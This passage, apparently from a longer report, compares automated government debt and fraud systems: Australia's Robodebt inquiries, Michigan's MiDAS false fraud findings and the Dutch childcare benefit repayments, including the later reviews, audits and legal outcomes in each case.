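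Carney's article also worried people at Social Services, where Campbell was now secretary. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017, but her superiors had declined her request for outside legal advice. In July 2018 a more senior official, Allyson Essex, approved a request for it. On 14 August the law firm Clayton Utz sent draft advice that did not support averaging.

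Social Services paid the firm but never had the advice finalised. Essex agreed in September that staff should prepare a submission to the minister, and Lumley chased the matter until December without result. The royal commission thought Essex might have "dithered" because the advice would have been a serious problem for Campbell, and accepted that two officials above or alongside Essex had not heard of the advice. The government continued to raise unlawful debts for more than a year after the draft arrived. Between 2017–18 and 2019–20, Human Services used averaging to calculate about 52 to 66 per cent of the scheme's debts.

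### The court cases and the Solicitor-General

In February 2019, a recipient named Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt five days later. The royal commission concluded that the department's strategy in the case was to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful.

Michael Manthorpe, by now the Ombudsman, included a section on the scheme's legality in the draft of his follow-up report. Leon wrote to him on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might prejudice the court case. Manthorpe removed the section. On 27 March the government's solicitors advised that Masterton had good prospects of success. Leon still did not correct what she had told Manthorpe, even though he sent her a copy of the final report two days later. The royal commission found that she had asked for the cut to avoid public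 and political scrutiny.

The solicitors also recommended getting an opinion from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions. Human Services took five months to prepare and deliver the request. During that time, on 6 June, Deanna Amato began the case that the government later conceded.

On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that the scheme's use of averaging did not comply with the law. In October another barrister told the department that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. Leon gave the Solicitor-General's opinion to Stuart Robert, then the responsible minister, on 29 October, and Social Services received it on 7 November. The department stopped raising debts from averaged income alone on 19 November, eight weeks after the opinion arrived.

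Robert had continued to defend the scheme publicly that year, citing accuracy figures that the royal commission said he knew could not be right. He told the commission that ministers had a duty to defend Cabinet's decisions. The commission replied that nothing obliges a minister to make false statements.

### Two inquiries, two sets of findings

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its July 2023 report. The anti-corruption commission at first decided not to investigate. After hundreds of complaints, its inspector found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision. Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner, then led the investigation, Operation Myrtleford. She heard 39 witnesses in private over 35 days and published her findings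 on 11 March 2026.

| Person and post at the time | Royal commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Deliberately misled Cabinet in 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
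| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knew that the 2015 submission misled Cabinet; in 2017 acted to keep the scheme's illegality from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
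| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

The royal commission had to explain how the scheme came about and how the government handled the warnings, so it could criticise carelessness and silence as well as dishonesty. It referred the six because their conduct might raise a corruption issue. Kilgour examined only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and asked whether each person's conduct met the legal definition of corruption, which in these cases meant acting dishonestly in an official role or breaching public trust. Kilgour agreed with many of the commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration", but wrote that such conduct was often not corruption.

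Kilgour made her findings on the balance of probabilities, meaning that something is more likely than not. Under a 1938 High Court decision, *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a grave allegation requires stronger evidence than a minor one, even at this standard. Australian royal commissions generally use the same approach, so the standard of proof explains little of the disagreement. It helps explain why Kilgour referred nobody for prosecution, since a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. A criminal court also could not have used key admissions that witnesses made to her.

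The two inquiries also disagreed about the facts. Kilgour was satisfied that Withnell had lied to Social Services about averaging. But she thought it reasonably possible that his colleagues had by then persuaded him the scheme needed no legislation, in which case he had not meant to mislead Cabinet. She attributed the lie to exhaustion and to pressure from Golightly, whom many witnesses described as a bully.

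The inquiries largely agreed about Wilson. Kilgour thought Wilson should have told the Ombudsman that Human Services had assured her in 2015 that it would not use averaging, and had then used it.

The royal commission and Kilgour differed most over Morrison. He had signed a brief that flagged a need for legislation, and five weeks later he took a submission to Cabinet that indicated none was needed. The royal commission thought he should have asked why. Kilgour replied that departments often settle such differences while drafting, and that ministers treat the final submission as their agreed advice. She thought that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him they now understood how the scheme complied with the law. This is a fair defence of Morrison, but it suggests that asking the same officials would have been a poor safeguard. Kilgour thought competent independent legal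 advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from proceeding without new legislation.

### Morrison's reply and the critics

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result. He expressed sympathy for the people harmed, but blamed officials for giving ministers wrong advice. He said history would have been very different if Social Services had not withheld its view that the scheme needed legislation.

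The evidence does not fully support two of Morrison's other claims. He wrote that the scheme's implementation began after he had left the portfolio. The online system did start after he left in September 2015, but staff had been averaging incomes by hand since July. He also took Kilgour's findings as proof that he had told the truth about a longstanding practice of averaging. The royal commission had rejected his evidence that officials told him of such a practice before the submission went to Cabinet. Kilgour found that staff had long averaged incomes as a last resort, but she considered it unnecessary to decide whether anyone had told him.

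*NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, an article in Monash Lens, argues that ministers can always answer "I was not advised" to escape blame, and that senior officials on fixed-term contracts have reason to please them instead of giving frank advice. The Labor government had already assigned "ultimate responsibility" to the previous government's ministers in its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

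The government released the sealed chapter the day after Kilgour's report. Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising" in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Others called for changes to the anti-corruption commission and better protection for whistleblowers, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The independent MP Kate Chaney wanted a law to govern automated decisions across the public service, as she wrote in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

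### Deference or concealment

Both inquiries found deliberate deception in early 2015 and early 2017, the two clearest cases of concealment, but they disagreed about how many people took part and whether anyone meant to deceive Cabinet. The scheme might never have started without the first deception, and the Ombudsman might have exposed it after less than two years if the second had not occurred.

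Pratt, Glenn and the ministers, including Keenan, accepted other people's assurances that averaging was lawful, and some of those people had an interest in keeping the scheme going. This deference made both deceptions more effective. It was deference to people rather than to a computer, as averaging is simple arithmetic with an obvious weakness.

Bundy had access to the March 2017 tribunal ruling, and Essex had access to the Clayton Utz draft. Both documents contradicted the department's position, so neither official needed anyone's assurance about it. Bundy did not read the ruling, and Essex left the Clayton Utz document in draft. In the workplace the royal commission described, a warning could fail even when nobody hid it, because staff feared giving superiors bad news and managers treated stopping the scheme as out of the question.

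## Michigan: how the MiDAS system produced false fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in October 2013, almost two years before Australian officials started averaging incomes for Robodebt. MiDAS made the same mistake of averaging incomes, but in Michigan this could lead to a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits.

### Why the state replaced its old system

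The agency had relied on a 30-year-old mainframe programmed in COBOL, an early business language. According to Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency wanted the replacement to pay only people entitled to benefits, process claims faster and save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff. The project took 26 months and cost US$44.4 million.

The agency also had reason to think it was missing fraud. The state's Auditor General estimated that mistakes and fraud had cost US$260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). Carr adds that the agency had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years and owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession.

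Two contractors did much of the work on MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, helped the state write its request for bids and managed the project. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt a product it already sold, and configured almost all of the system. The agency supplied the logic trees that determined which answers counted as fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes these roles.

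CSG gave the agency mixed advice on fraud. It urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh. It recommended spreading earnings evenly over the weeks when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. It also suggested offering fewer innocent explanations on the fraud questionnaire, such as a mistake. But CSG wanted the form to mention fraud and state the sums at stake, and it wanted an examiner to review each decision the system proposed. (An examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval.)

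The agency adopted income spreading but ignored the advice to make the form clearer. The request for bids, which CSG had helped to write, went further than the firm's advice on examiners. It called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

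### From a payroll record to a suspicion

Khadija Cole, one of the five people who brought that lawsuit, drew unemployment benefits from March to June 2014. MiDAS compared claimants' weekly reports with the wages their employers had reported for the whole quarter, which the agency spread evenly across the weeks.

Cole's February 2015 notice listed earnings of US$733.45 for each of the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June 2014, which matches a quarterly total of about US$9,535 divided by 13. MiDAS calculated that the agency had overpaid her by US$362 each week, or US$4,706 in all. As with Robodebt, spreading quarterly earnings evenly across weeks could make someone who had worked for only part of the quarter appear to have earned wages while on benefit.

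A claimant named Martin had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks, and she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures differed, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to win her case, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end, according to Northern Express.

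Other mismatches concerned why a job had ended, which matters because workers who quit may not qualify for benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo's former employer told the agency that she had left voluntarily, and an examiner then opened a fraud case against her. Class action lawsuits alleged that MiDAS treated workers as having quit when their employers said so, even if the employers had laid them off, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

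### The questionnaire

When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic notices and 14 if they used the post. If no answer arrived in time, the rules treated the claimant as having knowingly lied.

Cole had chosen to be contacted by email. On 12 February 2015, more than seven months after her benefits ended, MiDAS posted a questionnaire about her wages to her online account. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan records that the agency also emailed her to check the account, but she testified that she received no such email. On 26 February, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. A member of staff had opened the case, but the stages that followed were marked "batch", meaning they were automatic, and the system completed them within seconds. Cole said she first heard of the finding in the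 summer of 2016, when a bill came by post.

Many of these accounts were no longer in use. The agency had sent questions to the accounts of people who no longer drew benefits and had no reason to check them, according to an Associated Press report in the AI Incident Database. Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and her questionnaire appeared in May 2014. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but said they gave no sign of being important. Wanda Stokes, whose department oversaw the agency, apologised to claimants in early 2017.

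Some notices went to old addresses. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires and fraud notices to an address she had left. Michelle Davison gave the agency a new address in December 2014, after the post office had returned a notice sent to her old one. The agency never resent her questionnaire, and 17 days later it issued a fraud finding against her.

Replying did not necessarily help. The form asked whether claimants had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. The agency's rules treated claimants as having committed fraud if they answered "yes" to the first question, or if they answered "no" but gave one of three particular reasons in answer to the second, such as needing the money. Honest claimants who have lost a job also need the money, but MiDAS had no other way of judging intent. *When I Got Laid Off, I Applied for Unemployment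 Benefits* (Gerdes, Gray and colleagues, 2016) quotes the Auditor General's objection that this reason might not be adequate evidence of intent.

The agency's earlier forms were better. One that Hyon Pak received in September 2012 described his employer's allegation, warned that it would lead to a fraud finding, and let him answer in his own words. The MiDAS form contained no facts about the case and did not warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud.

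Even so, the agency was already finding fraud with little investigation before it had MiDAS. In a 2010 bankruptcy case, a judge noted that the agency had penalised a woman named Turner without a hearing, after inviting her to answer some questions by post. Staff had some discretion under the old system, but the logic trees removed it.

### What a US$1,000 overpayment could cost

After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent the claimant three documents. The first explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them, the second accused them of misleading the agency, and the third listed what they owed. The first two had the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted on purpose. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal if there was a good reason for the delay.

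State law set the penalty at twice the overpayment if this was less than US$500, and at four times the overpayment if it was US$500 or more. Interest was 12 per cent. A claimant who had supposedly received US$1,000 too much would therefore owe the following after a year:

| | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Benefit to repay | US$1,000 |
| Penalty (four times the benefit) | US$4,000 |
| Interest on the benefit for one year | US$120 |
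| Total | US$5,120 |

The sum assumes that the penalty did not attract interest. Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans ruled by computers* (2019) describes a man named Russell, whose supposed overpayment of US$4,300 became a debt of about US$22,000 under MiDAS. This fits the assumption, since the benefit and the penalty come to US$21,500 and a year's interest on the benefit alone would add US$516.

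Because of the US$500 threshold, an overpayment of US$499 produced a debt of US$1,497 before interest, while one of US$500 produced a debt of US$2,500. Cole's penalty was US$18,824, on top of the US$4,706 in benefits.

If claimants did not appeal in time or pay voluntarily, MiDAS requested the claimants' tax refunds from the federal and state tax authorities. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. It seized more than US$10,000 from Russell and US$5,983.71 from Mendyk.

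Gerdes and colleagues explain that when people filed for bankruptcy, the agency routinely asked the court not to cancel what they owed. In July 2016 James Boyd, a federal bankruptcy judge, ruled on a debt of US$39,400 that the agency had imposed on Barrid Green before it had MiDAS. Boyd refused to treat the agency's finding as conclusive because the agency had not identified the examiner and there was no evidence of how that person had weighed Green's answers. But after hearing the evidence himself, Boyd found that Green had concealed a part-time job while drawing benefits, and he upheld the debt.

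### Information the system lacked

Charette writes that MiDAS also apparently based some fraud findings on missing or corrupt data, and that it accused some people who had never received unemployment benefits. He reports that in early 2018 the agency was still refusing to explain exactly why the system had failed, so it is hard to tell how many false findings came from bad data.

Some older records were difficult for MiDAS to use. Pak had answered his 2012 questionnaires by hand, and a staff member had to type in his answers before the system could process them in December 2014. In other cases, information arrived after the original decision. Such information was involved in 7.5 per cent of the reversals when the agency later reviewed cases that staff had partly handled.

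### How automatic findings ended

After the agency introduced MiDAS, the number of people it suspected of fraud rose to about five times the earlier average, according to Charette. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency and later headed its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud because fraud findings needed substantial evidence. The agency did not follow his advice, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not tell whether he had given it to Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or to her predecessor, Steve Arwood.

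Warnings also came from outside the agency. In October 2014 the Michigan Compensation Appellate Commission, a state appeals body, held that one of the agency's fraud notices was insufficient because it gave a conclusion without any facts. In May 2015 Steve Gray, a lawyer for unemployed workers, and Luke Shaefer wrote to the US Department of Labor about claimants who had moved house and learned they had been accused of fraud only when the agency was about to take their money.

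By July, Gray was publicly calling the findings "robo-fraud". Michigan Public (2015) reported his criticism and the case of a man named Patterson, who had hired a lawyer with US$2,000 he had set aside for his taxes. A judge found no evidence that Patterson had committed fraud.

Moffet-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015. According to the district court, she did so because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Charette instead attributes the decision to federal pressure and a lawsuit. The Department of Labor was reviewing the agency that year, but its written warning came on 4 September, after the shut-off. A federal official told Moffet-Massey that an automated system could not make fraud determinations. She replied a week later that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The department formally ruled against the practice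 in November.

Michigan's own law already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims. The court thought it obvious that MiDAS was not one.

That August the agency also withdrew 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge so that its staff could review them. By late September they had examined 7,328 and still considered only 8 per cent fraud, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). People with strong cases were probably more likely to have appealed, so this rate may not apply to everyone MiDAS accused.

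### What the state auditor found in 2016

The first of the Auditor General's two 2016 audits, published in February, examined MiDAS. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, and that judges sided with the agency in only 21 per cent of cases that did not involve fraud. Judges sided with the agency in 8 per cent of fraud cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

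The second audit, in April, examined how the agency treated claimants. Between October 2013 and March 2015, the agency had made 60,324 fraud findings on 47,350 claims. Of the 60 findings auditors reviewed, 46 concerned 22 people who had not replied to the agency's questions. They faced penalties totaling US$184,795, an average of about US$8,400 each. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it suggests that a large share of all the findings were based on claimants' failure to reply.

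The auditors accepted that the agency had met the official requirements for contacting people, but thought it should have tried again before accusing anyone of fraud. They criticised it for not following up when the post office returned its letters. They found that it had broken state and federal rules by leaving its reasons, and the facts behind them, out of its notices. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) also reported that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

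The agency agreed, and said staff now investigated and decided fraud cases to make sure notices included this information. But an inadequate notice was not always enough to overturn an accusation. In February 2016, Judge Goldstein held that the agency had denied a claimant, Di Gregorio, a fair process by accusing him of making a false statement without identifying it. The Michigan Compensation Appellate Commission reversed the ruling because it thought Goldstein had exceeded his authority.

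### The state's own reviews

In 2016, the agency worked with the US Department of Labor to review 22,427 of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically. It concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

In 2017 the agency extended the review to cases that staff had partly handled, and in August it published results for everyone who had received a fraud penalty between October 2013 and August 2015 and had not appealed. Reviewers checked whether the agency had overpaid each person and, if so, whether that person had tried to commit fraud. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final figures.

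| Review | Who had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| January to May 2017 (interim) | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| August 2017 (final) | Both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

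The reversal rate for automatic findings fell from 93 to 85 per cent as the agency reviewed more of them. If the 40,195 cases include all those reviewed in 2016, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the rest. The two groups also changed between the releases. The agency put about 28,000 cases in the partly handled group in May but only 22,589 in August, so the interim and final rates are not strictly comparable.

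A person whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that 72 per cent of the reversals in the interim results involved wages it had averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers reversed such a case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. In many of these cases, therefore, nobody had established whether there was an overpayment. Some claimants may have concealed earnings that the agency could no longer prove.

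In another 15 per cent of the interim reversals, staff contacted the claimant and obtained information the agency did not already have. In 5 per cent, they found that there had been no overpayment.

The final review left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017 and was refunding US$20.8 million by August, WKAR reported.

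### Reconciling the totals

News reports and official statements give several figures for the number of people MiDAS falsely accused. Most of these figures count cases rather than people, and one person could have several cases.

| Published figure | What the state had counted |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | The 20,965 cases reversed in the 2016 review |
| 34,000 | 85 per cent of the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone |
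| 40,000 | People whose cases were under review in May 2017, whether or not the findings were false |
| 44,000 | The 43,928 cases reversed by August 2017 |

The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) correctly referred to cases, but Open Minds reported them as people. Charette's figure of "34,000-plus individuals" also seems to be a number of cases. Carr's figure of 40,000 wrongly accused people probably comes from the agency's May 2017 statement that it was reviewing roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. Carr pairs it with the 93 per cent error rate, which came from the smaller 2016 review. The total of 43,928 appears in MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

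The final review allows an estimate of how many people had fraud findings reversed. According to MIRS News Service, it covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, and the agency upheld 18,856 of the cases. Anyone who did not get a reversal must have had at least one upheld case, so at most 18,856 people went without a reversal and at least 31,054 people had a fraud finding reversed. The maximum is 43,928, if each reversal concerned a different person. The familiar figure of 40,000 falls within this range, although it began as a count of something else. The range does not include people who cleared their names on appeal.

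### Zynda v. Arwood

Claimants had also sued agency officials in federal court in *Zynda v. Arwood*. The settlement, in early 2017, legally bound the state to its promise to review every computer-generated fraud case. The state also agreed to suspend collection of the debts that MiDAS had imposed automatically. From then on, it had to tell people what it accused them of and let them respond before it tried to collect. The settlement also ended the practice of spreading quarterly income, according to Bridge Michigan.

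The state legislature passed a bill on fraud findings in December 2016. Michigan law now forbids the agency from finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. The agency now has three years to make a fraud finding, down from six.

The reviews came too late to prevent some of the damage. Cahoo filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, months before the agency reversed its finding against her in early 2017. Davison and Pak had already lost tax refunds when they won their cases. Mendyk and Cole, who were also in bankruptcy, signed agreements in spring 2017 admitting fraud. Mendyk agreed to pay US$6,793.70 but still maintained that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake. Other claimants sought damages in state court through the Bauserman case, which ended in the US$20 million settlement of 2024.

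### Later audits and a replacement

The agency kept MiDAS for its other work. A follow-up audit in February 2020 criticised how the agency handled phone calls, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020). During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agency's main problem became overpayment. Bridge Michigan reported that a January 2023 audit estimated the agency had paid US$10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or possibly ineligible. Software was only part of the reason. Eligibility rules had also changed several times, and the agency pointed out that lawmakers from both parties had urged it to pay quickly.

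In December 2023, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the auditors found that the agency had programmed MiDAS incorrectly. As a result, the agency had undercharged at least 49.4 per cent of penalties against people it believed had committed fraud, and might have missed another US$840 million. MiDAS had earlier imposed the full fourfold penalty on thousands of people who had not committed fraud.

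In a written response, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed slow software changes on its ageing system and its dependence on the vendor. Its press release that month, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed in* (2023), called the technology antiquated when MiDAS was ten years old.

By then the agency had chosen a US$78 million replacement called uFACTS from the consultancy Deloitte, according to Michigan Business Network's *Audit of Unemployment Claims Processing Ignores Context, Reforms*. The agency aimed to have the new system working by 2025. In June 2025 the Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2025) published a report on the state's use of federal money in the year to September 2024. Other auditors examined unemployment insurance for the report and gave the programme a qualified opinion, meaning that it had met federal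 requirements only with significant exceptions. According to the report, the amount of spending in question could not be determined.

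## The Netherlands: how small errors led to demands for full repayment

If a parent had paid slightly too little towards her childcare, the Dutch tax administration decided that she had not been entitled to any benefit that year. This turned small shortfalls into much larger debts without any penalty, whereas in Michigan it was penalties that could turn a US$1,000 overpayment into a debt of more than US$5,000.

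### Advances and settlement

Childcare benefit began in 2005 under the Childcare Act. A second law passed that year, the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, set common rules for paying and recovering it and three other benefits. Parents estimated their income and hours of care in advance, and the tax administration's benefits department paid them based on those estimates. After the year ended, the department compared the estimates with the actual figures and settled the difference.

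The settlement could take years. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, explains that the department had inadequate computers until 2011 and sometimes checked claims five years after paying them. Parents then had to find old contracts, timesheets and proof of payment.

Careful parents could also end up in debt. Maaike van Tuyll, the childcare director at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, told the inquiry that misjudging the hours of care by half an hour a day could make a difference of €1,200 over a year. About 15 per cent of parents faced a large repayment even though they had met every condition. These parents had actually been overpaid, because they had received benefit for care they had not used.

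The department demanded much larger repayments when it decided that a parent had broken a condition. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and they needed a written contract that stated the hours, the hourly rate and how long the arrangement would last. If a parent had not paid her whole share, could not prove that she had, or had a contract with a detail missing, the department set her benefit for the whole year to zero. Under this approach, which the inquiry called "all or nothing", everything the department had paid her counted as an overpayment, even though parents had usually already spent the money on childcare.

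### A shortfall of €100

Suppose a year's childcare costs €13,000. A parent receives €12,000 in benefit and owes the other €1,000 herself, but she pays only €900 of it, so the childminder receives €12,900. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent must repay the full €12,000, which is 120 times the amount she failed to pay.

A proportional rule would let her keep the same share of the costs that she did pay:

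12,000 / 13,000 × 12,900 = €11,907.69

She would then owe €92.31. (This assumes that her income was what she had estimated, since a different income would change the share that the state covers.)

Marseille, a law professor, told the inquiry that the courts would have accepted an intermediate rule under which a parent who could not account for 10 per cent of her own share lost 10 per cent of the benefit.

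| Rule | Benefit she keeps | Amount she repays |
|---|---:|---:|
| All or nothing | €0 | €12,000 |
| Benefit reduced by the unpaid percentage of her own share | €10,800 | €1,200 |
| Benefit in proportion to the costs paid | €11,907.69 | €92.31 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, parents with the lowest incomes lost the most because the benefit covered a larger share of their costs. At the top rate of 96 per cent, a parent with childcare costs of €13,000 received €12,480 and could lose all of it. A well-off parent who received a third of the same costs would lose about €4,333 for the same mistake.

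In one actual case, a parent had childcare costs of €11,891 in 2013 and could prove that she had paid €11,775.56. According to Nextens, a tax news service, the department gave the difference of €115.44, just under 1 per cent, as a reason to refuse her the whole year's benefit. She had to take the case to the country's highest administrative court, which ruled in April 2019 that the gap was too small to count as a failure to pay.

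### How the strict reading became the rule

Neither law stated that a partial payment cancelled the whole benefit. The Childcare Act based the benefit on the parents' ability to pay and the cost of the care. Section 26 of the General Act required parents to repay the full amount reclaimed, but did not specify how large that amount should be. In the example, it could be €92.31 or €12,000. The department reached the larger sum by treating full payment of the costs as a condition for receiving any benefit.

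In 2009 the department was investigating De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency that offered parents "free" care. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, what to do about parents who had paid nothing themselves. He advised judging each case individually and saw room for a reduced benefit, though he thought the strict reading was "arguable". The department chose the strict reading because it regarded these parents as fraudsters. It sought the courts' approval but did not consult ministers. Later it applied the same rule to parents who had only made administrative errors.

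Parliament had given officials no way to make exceptions. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on new laws, recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the department to work like a machine. Members of parliament proposed a similar clause but never voted on it.

The Council of State also contains the highest administrative court, whose judgments made the strict reading harder to abandon. In December 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, agreed to a plan under which De Appelbloesem parents would pay only a sum equal to their own share of the costs. That same week, the court upheld a demand for full repayment in one of these cases. Officials told Weekers he no longer had a legal alternative, and he accepted their advice.

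In the December judgment, the judges said that a childminder could return the parent's share as a gift, if the two had agreed on it, without affecting the benefit. Oddly, this meant that a parent who paid €1,000 and got it back could keep her €12,000 benefit, while one who paid €900 and got nothing back could lose the same amount.

In late 2014 the tax administration itself proposed changing the law so that parents would repay much less. Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, asked in the margin of a memo why parents had to repay everything. He promised to phone Lodewijk Asscher, the minister responsible for childcare policy, if Asscher's officials resisted. They did resist, but nobody told Wiebes, so he never called. Asscher told the inquiry that his officials had not shown him the proposal.

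### CAF 11

In 2013 news media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. In response, the tax administration set up a team known as CAF to find "facilitators", meaning people who organised fraud by others. Many of its investigations concerned childcare providers. CAF could not stop benefits itself, but when it suspected a provider, the benefits department often stopped payments to all of that provider's customers.

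Hans Blokpoel, the manager in charge of CAF, described the people it dealt with as 80 per cent "bad" and 20 per cent "good". He later told the inquiry that he had no particular evidence for these figures and had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer. The head of the tax administration nevertheless accepted the approach in February 2014. That month, managers also lowered the threshold for stopping someone's benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

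CAF's eleventh case concerned a childminding agency called Dadim.

| Date | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Two reports of concerns about Dadim | Municipal health service |
| Late 2013 | Sixteen visits to childminders | CAF staff |
| 10 April 2014 | Decision to stop benefits for about 302 parents | Managers in the benefits department, one of whom also worked for CAF and issued the order |
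| Late May 2014 | Inspection of Dadim's records | CAF staff |
| After the inspection | Conclusion that there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim | Officials, after consulting fraud investigators and prosecutors |

The department had decided to stop the payments more than a month before anyone inspected the agency, and it did not reverse the decision when the inspection found no evidence of fraud. Its order gave little or no reason. Parents then had to prove that they were entitled to the benefit, and in almost every case the department decided that they had failed. It reclaimed what it had paid them for 2012, 2013 and 2014.

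The National Ombudsman, who investigated the treatment of 232 of these families, found that the department had not told them which documents were missing or inadequate. A parent who had sent a folder of papers could not tell whether the problem was a contract, a timesheet or a bank statement, or explain in an objection why the department was wrong. Some parents waited two years for an answer to their objections.

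Stopping the benefit could leave parents unable to pay for childcare, which the department then used as grounds to reclaim the benefit. Nextens describes a family that could no longer afford childcare from September to December 2014 because the payments had suddenly stopped. The department argued that the family had not paid all its costs for 2014 and reclaimed the benefit for that year. In March 2017 the highest administrative court ruled in another CAF 11 case that the department had broken the rules on suspending payments and had to assess the months before and after the stop separately.

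Five days later Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the department, wrote a memo advising its managers to compensate the parents. She asked how they could have stopped the benefits of 300 people without a valid reason and then ignored objections for two years. According to the department's director, Gerard Blankestijn, the managers did not discuss the substance of the memo. They invited the parents' lawyer, González Pérez, to talks about a solution, where officials asked her for more documents.

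The Ombudsman also recommended compensation, in August 2017. The next month Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessary harm, an answer he later called "idiotic". His successor, Menno Snel, believed for more than a year that CAF 11 was an isolated case. By August 2019 his officials had identified 8,405 parents in other CAF cases, but they advised him not to suspend collection of their debts, partly because doing so might look like an admission that these cases had gone wrong too. He suspended collection in November, under pressure from parliament.

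In the inquiry's account of CAF 11, people made all the main decisions without an algorithm. Health officials reported Dadim, CAF staff investigated it, a manager ordered the stop, and case workers judged the parents' documents and objections. Elsewhere, the department used a risk model to choose applications for checking. Computers also produced reminders and enforcement orders, which officials said in 2019 they could not switch off for technical reasons. But staff could have applied the all-or-nothing rule by hand, without either system.

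### Intent or gross negligence

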